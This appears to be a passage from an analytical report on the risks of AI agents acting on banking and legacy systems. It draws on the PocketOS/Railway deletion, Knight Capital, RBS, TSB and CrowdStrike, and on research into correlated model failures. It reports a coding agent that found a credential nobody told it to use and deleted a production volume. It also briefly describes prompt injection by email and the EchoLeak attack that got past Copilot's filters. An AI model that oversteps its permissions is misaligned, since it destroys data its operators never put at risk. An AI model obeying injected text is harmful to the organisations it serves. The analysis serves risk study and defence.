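Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab replies that PocketOS could have created a token limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's token-creation process did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Both are partly right. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the deletion. But these limits restrict where a token works, not what it can do there, so PocketOS could not have used them to create a token that could only change domains.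 Railway does offer finer permissions for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

PocketOS was also at fault for keeping a powerful token in a file the agent could read and for having no recent backup outside Railway. Crane says the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. That is a reasonable defence of storing the token but not of the missing backup, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

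The most important fault was probably that Railway immediately carried out deletion requests sent directly by programs. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so with the same delay PocketOS could have cancelled it and lost nothing. Railway has since added the delay to requests from programs, and Tom's Hardware read Railway's post as an admission of some responsibility.

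Railway is a modern cloud service, so this case shows the effect of permissions rather than age. Abdelwahab calls the route the agent used "legacy", but Railway had been building its platform for only about five years. Its software was still designed on the assumption that callers would behave like deployment scripts, which delete a volume only if someone has written that step into them. This suggests that premise 2 also applies to new software, and that old systems are at greater risk mainly because they have accumulated more such assumptions.

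### Are these ordinary access-control errors?

A security engineer might reply that these failures are not specific to AI. A person or a script with the same token could have sent the same request, and Railway would have deleted the same volume. At Tymshare, a compiler destroyed the billing records. The remedies are also familiar: narrower tokens, delayed deletion and backups in a separate place. Prisma, which sells database tools, lists other cases in which coding agents deleted data, including one that removed 87 tables after a warning about the database's structure. Prisma responded by leaving the reset command out of its new version, which also protects customers from mistakes made by careless people.

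The objection is right about the remedies, but it leaves out how likely each kind of caller is to cause the damage. A caller can do harm only through actions that its credentials permit and that it might attempt. A script that changes web domains attempts only a few actions, and anyone can read them in its code. Such a script could use PocketOS's token for years without deleting anything. The excess permission would be a latent defect, a fault in running software that shows only under certain conditions. An agent may attempt almost anything its tools allow. The one at PocketOS looked for a credential that nobody had told it to use, then used it for a purpose that nobody had requested.

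A person could do that as well. Abdelwahab argues that people understand why production matters more than staging, and that they stop and ask for help after a mistake, whereas an agent tends to carry on. Railway has an interest in drawing this contrast, and it is rather generous to people, given that two Citigroup employees missed the extra zeros. But even an agent as careful as an engineer could cause more accidents, because it does more work. Suppose each takes a destructive shortcut once in every 10,000 obstacles. An engineer who meets five obstacles a day would take one about every eight working years, while a company whose agents meet 500 a day would see one every 20 days.

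Prompt injection can give an agent a new task through a sentence in an email, which cannot happen with a fixed script that changes domains. Fraudsters often deceive employees by email too, but an employee may become suspicious of a strange request and call the supposed sender, while an agent may act on it within seconds. Wording that works on one copy of an agent may also work on other copies, including those in other organisations.

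Agents make old mistakes in access control more dangerous. This matters for banks whose agents use an employee's identity, as IBM's CICS agents do. Employees often have more access than any single task needs, and banks rely on training and judgement to keep them from misusing it. An agent with the same identity gets all of that access. IBM's agents only read data, so the main risk is disclosure. For an agent that makes payments, a bank would do better to create a separate identity with only the rights the task requires. The bank could then also tell from its logs whether a change came from the employee or the agent.

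## What earlier failures in financial software show

There is no public record of an agent causing a large loss on an old banking core, but financial firms had expensive software failures long before agents. Regulators have reconstructed three of them in detail: a trading loss at Knight Capital in 2012, a breakdown of overnight processing at Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) the same year, and TSB's move to a new core in 2018.

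### Knight Capital

Knight was a US stockbroker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its program SMARS took in customers' orders, split them where necessary and sent them to the market. According to the US securities regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anything had switched it on.

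In 2012 Knight Capital added code to SMARS, its order-routing system, for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight no longer used, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no field in each order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. On 1 August, customers' orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg.

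Knight Capital's order router, SMARS, turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Another part of Knight's software had detected that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS, so it kept sending orders. An agent can similarly pay twice if the reply confirming its first payment is lost.

Knight could not delete the trades because other firms were on the other side of them. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, but this made it worse because those servers then started running Power Peg as well. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

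### Royal Bank of Scotland

On Sunday 17 June 2012, the RBS group's technology team upgraded the batch scheduler that ordered overnight jobs for two of its banks, NatWest and Ulster Bank. On Monday night the jobs ran slowly and some failed, but staff completed them all manually. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) attributes the main failure to the team's removal of the upgrade on Tuesday, after which many jobs never appeared in the queues. The team had tested going back from Version 2 of the software to Version 1, but it had installed Version 2A, which contained an extra patch and was incompatible with Version 1.

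Staff reloaded the missing jobs by hand. Ulster Bank fell more than a day behind, so jobs from different days ran at once and interfered with one another. RBS's own accounts had a separate scheduler, but it depended on information from the other two banks, so RBS customers had problems too. Most systems at RBS and NatWest recovered by 26 June, and most at Ulster Bank by 10 July. The failure affected at least 6.5 million people in the UK, a tenth of the population. The banks paid UK customers about £70.3 million in compensation. The FCA fined them £42 million, and the PRA (2014), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined them another £14 million.

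This failure is weaker evidence against old technology than it may appear. The FCA found that the group had not underinvested, that its mainframe technology was under five years old and that its software was up to date. The problem was a lack of testing and records. In 2010, internal auditors reviewed the procedures for removing scheduler changes but could not fully test the controls because nobody had documented the steps taken in earlier cases. The auditors left this limitation out of their final report.

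RBS (2014) has since split the work among four schedulers, which makes it less likely that one fault will affect several of its banks.

### TSB

TSB separated from Lloyds in 2014 but continued to use Lloyds's computer platform. Its next owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move TSB to a new version of its own platform, Proteo. TSB made the main move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, with every account correct "to the penny", according to TSB (2019), but many customers could not access their accounts.

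The new platform ran in two data centres at once, so that one could take over if the other failed. The centres were supposed to be identical, but some of their settings differed. TSB had planned to test both together, then accepted a proposal from its supplier, a Sabadell subsidiary, to test only one. The full test would probably have revealed a configuration fault that later blocked online banking, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022). TSB's technology staff saw the change to the testing as purely technical and did not report it to the board as a risk.

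Customers who could not log in telephoned instead and overloaded the call centres. Others went to branches, where systems were also failing. Lunn (2019) reported in *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* that up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for several weeks, and that the failure cost TSB £330 million. TSB did not return to normal until 10 December, more than seven months later.

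The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) describes TSB's move to its new platform as irreversible, so TSB had to repair the platform while customers were using it. It did this without full design documents and with a supplier that depended on 85 other companies. According to QA Financial, a review by the law firm Slaughter and May found that the platform had more than 2,000 testing defects when it went live, and that the board had heard about only 800. TSB's board disagreed with parts of the review.

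### What carries over to agents

The Power Peg defect was harmless for seven years because no caller set the flag. Agents make it more likely that some caller will eventually trigger a defect like this. If an agent learns about an obsolete option from an old manual and chooses it once in 100,000 requests, then at 2,000 requests a day it would use the option about every 50 days. A fixed program would normally either never use the option or use it early enough for its programmers to notice.

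Knight's reused flag also resembles reason code 07 in the earlier bank example, where staff changed the code's meaning after a merger. In both cases, a new layer uses an old field with a new meaning, while an older part of the system still acts on the original meaning.

The problem of lost expertise also applies to AI agents, though AI may help with it as well as make it worse. An engineer who remembered Power Peg might have understood the 97 emails. A model that reads code could also have found that Power Peg was still callable, and AI companies advertise finding such hidden connections as one of the main uses of their products. A bank could therefore use one agent to look for latent defects before it lets another act on the system.

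Undoing a change worsened the failure at Knight, caused it at RBS and was impossible at TSB. A reversal is itself a change, so it needs its own test. A bank that expects to switch off a faulty agent and return to manual work needs to test that return too, because the staff who did the work may have moved on.

Each of the three failures began within days of a change that engineers knew about, so they had some idea where to look. An agent could cause a similar failure even if nobody had changed anything recently, because a customer worded a message unusually or the model happened to choose another tool.

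The biggest difference between these failures and an agent's is that an agent's may be harder to reproduce. An engineer could set up a copy of Knight's eighth server, send it an order with the flag set and watch the same runaway trading every time. The SEC concluded that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the fault. TSB's failure would be harder to repeat, because it needed two live data centres and a great deal of traffic. But an agent may act differently even when investigators recreate every condition they know about, so they may have to work out what happened from its logs.

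### Replaying an agent's run

One kind of replay rebuilds a past run without calling the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design in which software stores each model response under a hash of the complete request. During replay, the software returns the stored response when the same request recurs, and it handles tool calls the same way. The rest of the agent is ordinary code, so the agent goes through the same states as before.

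*Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives the conditions for replaying a recorded run. The task, code and settings must stay fixed, and the software around the model must be deterministic. The recording must contain every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. Before returning a stored result, the replay software must also check that the request matches the original request.

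With such a recording, investigators could see what BNY's agent read about "York", which query it sent and what came back. The recording alone would not show whether the agent would do the same again, so they would have to run the model repeatedly from the same point. If an error occurs once in 200 runs, they would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, and the vendor may have withdrawn that version of the model by then.

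*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) uses "replay" for these fresh runs and compares 2,957 of them, on invented financial cases, at several levels, from the final decision to the order of the tools. On tasks about faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case, a trade had a negative price. All three runs decided to quarantine the record, so a bank that compared only the decisions would have missed that just one run called the tool for referring it to a person.

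Newer models are also more consistent in their decisions than in the steps they take to reach them. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases and measured how many runs matched the most common result for their case. Decisions matched in 95% of runs for GPT-5.6 Terra and 94% for Claude Sonnet 5. The full path, which includes what the agent sent to each tool and what it got back, matched in 52% and 45% of runs. Some of these differences are only in wording, but others affect the evidence the agent finds. In one case, Sonnet 5 searched for past repairs with two different phrases, and one found nothing while the other found a record of 50 earlier cases.

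Logs that match between runs may also be incomplete. Khatchadourian took the logs of 48 runs and deleted the first tool call from each, then repeated the test with all the calls deleted. The logs still matched perfectly because they all had the same gap. Checking that the required tools appeared caught only half of the altered logs. Comparing each log with a second record, made as the tools finished, caught all of them. A bank that connects an agent to its core banking system may already have part of this second record in that system's transaction log.

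Privacy limits what a recording can keep. *Chronicle* (2026) removes secrets and personal data before it saves anything. That is sensible, but if an agent misread a customer's address, investigators may need the address that was removed.

### Was COBOL finance a monoculture?

Banks have relied on COBOL for decades. If their shared use of it counted as a monoculture, their record would suggest that finance can tolerate one, and perhaps that it could tolerate many banks using the same AI model.

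Banks shared a lot of technology, including IBM's mainframes and the payment networks. TSB used Lloyds's platform, and NatWest and Ulster Bank shared a scheduler. UK banks also settle payments with one another through a single Bank of England system. Deloitte's *Independent Review of RTGS Outage on 20 October 2014* (2015) examined an outage of that system. The FCA warned that an operational failure at one bank that settles payments can spread to others that depend on it.

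But the programs that decide what to do with a payment differ from bank to bank. Proteo was already working in Spain, yet the PRA noted that it required "significant customisation" for TSB. RBS used a commercial scheduler, CA-7, according to Computer Weekly's *Regulators fine Royal Bank of Scotland ₤56m for IT failure*. The failure came from the group's own untested change, so it would not have caused other CA-7 users' systems to fail that week.

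Separate programs can have the same fault if their programmers shared a habit. Many programmers stored years as two digits, which created the year 2000 problem in otherwise unrelated code. In that case, people knew the date of the failure in advance and had time to make repairs.

COBOL finance was therefore a monoculture in its machines and networks, but much less so in how it made decisions. Agents may make those decisions more alike, because many banks may use the same model to interpret a payment, even though each writes its own instructions and sets its own permissions. COBOL's record is poor evidence that sharing a model is safe, and the three failures are equally poor evidence that it is dangerous, since none of them came from a flaw in code that many firms shared.

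### Replacing the code instead of adding a layer

A bank can also use AI to replace old code rather than connect agents to it. In February 2026 Anthropic announced in *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) that its coding agent, Claude Code, could help companies modernise COBOL systems "in quarters instead of years". Thomas (2026) reported in *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* that IBM's shares fell 13.2% on the day of the announcement, their largest daily fall since October 2000.

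The announcement was more modest than the market's reaction. Anthropic mainly claimed that AI can automate the slow work of finding out what old code does, including links between programs that share a file or database. Engineers would still choose what to move first and decide whether the tests were sufficient. The announcement included no measurements. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization* quotes IBM's reply that "decades of hardware-software integration cannot be replicated by moving code". Both companies have products to sell, but their claims are compatible, since understanding a program is only part of replacing the system around it. Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI speeds up mainframe modernisation, but human experts remain key* reports that Manjunath Bhat, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, sees very little value in translating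 code without also modernising its architecture.

Measured results since then are encouraging, but they mostly concern tasks much smaller than a bank's systems. In April, *COBOL-Coder* (2026) found no existing benchmark for translating COBOL and built one from 143 pairs of COBOL and Java programs, taken from a collection of short programming exercises. In October, OpenAI's newest models passed most of the company's own COBOL migration tests, according to Smith (2026) in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*. Smith considers it harder to preserve business logic, exact arithmetic and behaviour in live use. Rosenbaum, in *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?*, argues that capturing most of a system's business rules is not enough when a project needs all of them. The point is sound, although Rosenbaum's company, Swimm, also works in this market.

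Companies are going ahead with AI rewrites of legacy code before better evidence is available. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, plans to replace nearly all its legacy code within two years and has set no limit on the AI budget, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026). No published test yet covers the translation of a complete banking core.

In translation, the model does its work once, and an ordinary program then runs without it. *Good to Go* (2026) applies the same idea to routine office tasks. An agent does a task once while software records its tool calls. The software then turns the recording into a template with blanks for details that change, such as the date. Later runs follow the template without the model. The paper reports a 99% success rate and 99% lower token use.

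Reusing one template would suit a daily report on late transfers better than BNY's malformed addresses, which can go wrong in new ways every day. It also repeats any mistake from the first run until someone notices. But staff can check one template much more thoroughly than thousands of separate decisions.

### Testing for the same behaviour

A translated program should do what the old one did. In the notation used earlier for a deterministic step, it should satisfy

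f_new(s, x) = f_old(s, x)

for every state s and input x that can occur. Nobody can test this directly. The 31-digit payment record alone has 10³¹ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 300 trillion years. Testers instead choose examples of each kind of case, which requires knowing what kinds exist. With undocumented software, often the only complete description is the old code.

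Small differences in arithmetic are easy to miss. COBOL normally drops extra decimal places unless the programmer asks for rounding. One day's interest on $2,500 at 3% a year is 20.55 cents, which a COBOL program would record as $0.20. A translation that rounds would record $0.21. Across a million accounts, about half would gain a cent, costing $5,000 a night. A test that ignored one-cent differences would pass every account.

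A new program may have to copy the old one's behaviour even when that behaviour is wrong. If an old program always reports a fee one day late, another may subtract a day to compensate. Correcting only the first program would make the second program's date a day early.

A bank can run both versions on the same live requests and compare the results. If 10 million requests produce no differences, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10 million similar requests would produce one. This estimate applies only to requests like those tested, so a comparison in June doesn't check a rule for the end of the year or for 29 February. At Knight, no order called Power Peg between 2003 and 2012, so a comparison at any time in those years would have missed it. A faithful translation would have preserved Power Peg, still without its counter.

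Matching the old program's results is also not enough. TSB's balances were correct, but the platform still failed because of its settings, code and capacity. A bank therefore has to test the new program with realistic traffic on the machines that will run it. Anthropic recommends moving one component at a time and running old and new code side by side, which would let a bank return to the old system, an option TSB lacked. But until the move is complete, the bank has to keep the two systems consistent, and the software that connects them adds another layer on top of the old code.

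## When a shared platform makes a failure larger

Banks that use the same AI model to interpret payments may start to make the same mistakes. According to Premise 4, such sharing widens the effects of a failure. How much wider they become depends on what the banks share and how similar their payments are.

### Platform, model and product

Companies that use agents can share a platform, a model or a finished product.

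A platform is the cloud service that software runs on, including its data centres, networks and login systems. When it fails, customers usually lose service, whatever they use it for. The same outage could stop BNY's agent from repairing an address and an airline from selling tickets.

A shared model can fail by returning wrong answers that look like right ones. If it misreads "York", each bank that uses it may discover the error separately, from its own customers' complaints.

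A product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot adds instructions, permissions, filters and connectors to a model. The EchoLeak attack got past Copilot's filters and used Copilot's access to company files, so a company running the same model in its own software would not have had that vulnerability. For the same reason, a bank that replaces the model inside a product may still have the product's flaws.

Agents that use different models can still share other components, such as the service that connects them to those models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models but reached 29 of them through a single service, OpenRouter. An outage there would have cut off all 29, however differently they answered. They measured only the models themselves, but they recommend comparing whole agents, including their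 instructions, memory and tools, because these additions may make two agents more alike or less.

### The same average, a much worse day

Suppose 100 organisations each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. On average one fails per day whether or not they share a component, but sharing changes how the failures cluster. If the failures are independent, nobody fails on 37% of days, and ten or more fail together about once in 13 million days. If all 100 depend on one component that fails on 1% of days, all 100 fail together on about one day in 100, and none fail on the other days.

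Most real cases lie between these extremes. The pairwise correlation r measures how far two organisations tend to fail together. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the standard formula:

r = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Here p is the chance that each one fails. If failures are independent, r is 0, and if the two always fail together, r is 1. The number of failures among N organisations then has the variance

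Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The 1 in the brackets stands for each organisation's own variation, and (N − 1)r for its tendency to fail along with the N − 1 others. For 100 organisations with p = 0.01, the variance is 0.99 when r = 0 and 0.99 × 20.8, or 20.6, when r = 0.2. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rises from about 1 failure to 4.5. Even r = 0.01, which is too small to notice by comparing two banks, almost doubles the variance for 100 banks.

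The variance does not fully determine how bad the worst days are. The table includes two situations with r = 0.2. In one, a shared outage hits everyone on one day in 500, and the remaining failures are independent. In the other, 4.8% of days are difficult, and each organisation has a 20.8% chance of failing on each of those days and no chance on other days.

| Situation | Average failures per day | Standard deviation | Ten or more fail |
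|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 | 1.0 | 1 day in 13 million |
| r = 0.2, occasional shared outage | 1 | 4.5 | 1 day in 500 |
| r = 0.2, difficult days | 1 | 4.5 | 1 day in 21 |
| r = 1, one shared component | 1 | 9.9 | 1 day in 100 |

The shared outage resembles a platform failure, which is rare but affects every organisation. The difficult days are more like a shared model receiving an unfamiliar kind of payment, when about 21 of the organisations fail.

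### Why copies of one model fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why separately written programs might fail together, starting from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. Let q(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version of a program fails on input x. The average of q over all inputs, E[q], is the overall failure rate p.

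If two copies receive the same x, and nothing else connects them, both fail with probability q(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is E[q²]. If their failures were independent, it would be E[q]², which is smaller unless every input is equally hard. The difference is the variance of q.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each have a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26, rather than 0.25. The excess comes entirely from the shared condition, since the coins don't influence each other.

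With agents, the excess can be much larger. Suppose two banks use copies of an agent that gets 1% of payments wrong, and both receive the same payment.

- If the agent has a 1% chance of error on every payment, both copies are wrong on 0.01% of payments, and r = 0.
- If it is wrong half the time on 2% of payments and never on the rest, both are wrong on 0.5%, and r = 0.49.
- If it is always wrong on 1% of payments, such as those for York in Western Australia, both are wrong on 1%, and r = 1.

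Failures are therefore less correlated between copies when they come from random variation than when they come from a shared systematic error. Claude Opus 5.5 had both kinds of failure in *FinancialAuditBench*. It failed 31% of single runs. It failed 13% of the tasks every time and had varying results on another 43%, so it must have failed about 42% of its runs on that second group. If the tasks in that group were equally hard, two copies given the same task would both fail about 21% of the time (0.13 + 0.43 × 0.42²), compared with 10% if their failures were independent. That is a correlation of about 0.5, and it would be higher if some of those tasks were harder than others.

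Repeatable inference can make shared failures more common, which complicates the case for it. If Opus 5.5 always gave the same answer to the same task, two copies would both fail on 31% of tasks, instead of about 21%.

Copies of a model can have the same blind spot, but it makes banks fail together only when they meet similar inputs. If two banks face the same case a tenth of the time and unrelated cases otherwise, the correlation falls to a tenth, from 0.49 to about 0.05. Among 100 banks, that would still multiply the variance by nearly six. Some events, such as a new payment format, give every bank the same input at once. An attacker can do so deliberately by sending the same malicious text to all of them.

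Eckhardt and Lee also studied programs that vote. In one invented example, each program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. Because some inputs are harder than others, the vote cuts it by a factor of only about 100. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent. On an input that most programs get wrong, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

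### Independent programmers with the same mistakes

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

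Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. About half of all the faults occurred in at least two programs. The programmers had met the same difficult parts of the problem without copying one another, and the preliminary analysis found that programs from both universities shared faults.

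The experiment covered only one small problem, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that using several versions is useless. They suggested that common faults may be more likely to survive testing. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If every bank tested its agents on the same benchmark, most of the remaining errors might be shared.

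In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using five agent products, including Claude Code and Codex, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the initial tests. In a million test cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake again concerned geometry. Many programs drew the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

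Changing the agent product helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same product (65%) failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs from different products (55%). Both programs in a pair had the same specification, and their models had probably been trained on much of the same text.

Voting still helped, although correlation reduced the benefit of using different programs. A single program failed 387 times in a million on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times.

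### How alike different models' errors are

Choosing a different company's model from its neighbours may only partly protect a bank from shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second set, with more possible answers, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

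Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou allowed for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answer to the same question. They scored each pair of models so that 0 means no more shared failure than expected and 1 is the maximum. Across ten benchmarks, the most similar pairs averaged 0.17 and the least similar 0.09. So different models still share errors, but the excess looks smaller after this correction.

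Their way of measuring similarity could help a bank that can't see inside the models it buys. They compressed the text of two models' answers together, as a zip program would. If the answers share patterns, the combined file is smaller. After adjusting for how often each character appeared, they found that pairs with fewer shared patterns also tended to share fewer errors on unrelated tests. The relationship was consistent across the benchmarks but weak (a rank correlation of −0.22). Comparing the meaning of the answers did not identify the pairs that shared fewer errors.

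In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from different models achieved 44% of the reliability improvement that would be possible if the programs failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was 24%. Changing the prompt made little difference. Programs shared more failures on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. A bank that adds a second model to catch the first one's errors may therefore get less help on unusual cases.

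Unlike Kim and colleagues, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models. The two studies measure different things. In a multiple-choice test, a strong model may avoid easy mistakes and choose only the most tempting wrong answer, which other strong models also choose. A program can be wrong in many ways, and the programming study measured whether two programs failed the same test, regardless of what they produced. Repairing an address is more like the programming task, but "York" has only a few tempting answers, as a multiple-choice question does.

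Forecasting produced the highest correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 questions from a forecasting website. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and describes the three models as a single source with some noise. But the method itself produces some correlation, because it subtracts the outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast. Two forecasters who answered 30% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, however they reached that number. The models are also several generations old.

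Agents that communicate can become more likely to succeed or fail together. In tests reported in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), this often happened when agents debated or passed answers down a chain rather than working separately. The effect was much stronger on some benchmarks than others.

Correlation also limits how much a bank gains by using several copies of a model to check one another. If 11 agents were each wrong 5% of the time, independently of one another, a majority would be wrong about 6 times in a million. *The Six Sigma Agent* models correlation as a chance r that all the agents share one result. With r = 0.2, the majority would be wrong about 1% of the time, or 10,000 times in a million. The paper concludes that 11 such agents can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but that doesn't follow from its own formula, which gives an error rate of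 about 5% at that correlation, no better than a single agent.

Unanimous agreement can therefore be misleading. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating it as a possible warning sign in ambiguous or unfamiliar cases, and adding other kinds of checks, such as human review and fixed rules. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) similarly notes that if 21 portfolio-construction agents share a model, their apparent diversification may hide a single bet. The paper's agents use different deterministic methods to calculate the portfolios, so the danger is mainly in the stage where models judge the results. A bank could likewise let an agent propose a country code and have a fixed program compare it with the postcode.

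### One update on 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike's failure on 19 July 2024 shows how far the same fault can spread. The company's security software runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, so an error in it can crash the whole computer. That day, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file of rules for detecting attacks.

According to the company's later analysis, the rules were of a type with 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. This defect stayed latent, like Power Peg at Knight Capital, because earlier files accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. The new file required a particular value there. The software tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

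Only a small share of Windows machines crashed, but the damage was disproportionate because many of them were at airlines, hospitals and banks. Large organisations were the most likely to buy this kind of protection.

A central repair can reach every affected computer only if those computers can still receive it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But many of those that had crashed could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time.

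The crash was easy to detect. CrowdStrike could have sent the file to a few thousand computers first, seen them fail and stopped. A faulty update to a language model might be harder to catch this way. Suppose it raises an agent's error rate on payments from 1% to 2%. Someone would have to check roughly 900 payments to have an 80% chance of noticing the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Gradual release still helps, but only if the vendor waits until enough payments have been checked, and the checker knows what each payment should have been.

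### The dispute over monoculture

Security specialists argued about monoculture long before language models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* quotes their call for society to become "less dependent on a single operating system from a single vendor". Freedom to Tinker (2004) gives two reasons for what it calls the monoculture penalty: attackers prefer a common product because it offers more targets, and malicious software spreads faster when most of the computers it reaches run that product.

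Both reasons apply to attacks on agents. A prompt injection that works on a popular product is worth more to an attacker than one that works only on a single bank's own software. The reasons are much less relevant to accidents, such as a misread address, because no attacker is choosing the target.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity* with six others, later described flaws in the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010), he wrote that a single system set up by experts can be much safer than two set up by people who know each less well. He also wrote that two systems provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties or millions of genomes in the comparison with nature. He added that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, so a second system gives attackers another way in.

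The example of 100 organisations partly supports this. If half depend on one provider and half on another, and each provider fails independently on 1% of days, the standard deviation falls from 9.9 to 7.0. Fifty organisations fail together on about 2% of days, and all 100 fail on one day in 10,000. A second provider helps, but the organisations' failures are still far from independent of one another.

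In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (2009) argue that the usual fear of monoculture oversimplifies, and that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence against attackers. Automated diversity means that software varies its copies in ways users don't notice, for example by storing data at different places in memory, so an attack that relies on one arrangement fails on most machines. Random variation in a model's answers has a slightly similar effect, but nobody designed it for that purpose, and it does nothing about an error that every copy makes.

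Geer later seemed less certain. In ACM Queue, Geer called it a "head-scratching question" whether making all computers alike helps or harms security.

A shared algorithm can also make decisions worse overall, even when it is more accurate than the alternatives and nothing goes wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms choose in random order, each hiring one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiters or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

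A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose one candidate is much better than the rest. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 80% of the time, while each firm's recruiters do so 60% of the time. A wrong ranking puts the best candidate third or lower. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the best candidate 80% of the time, because the second firm follows the same ranking as the first, even when it is wrong. If both rely on their recruiters, one of them succeeds 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²), because the second firm's recruiters rank the candidates independently. But neither firm will want to give up the algorithm. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm has a 40% chance of hiring the best candidate with the algorithm and a 36% chance without it. If its rival doesn't, those chances are 56% and 42%.

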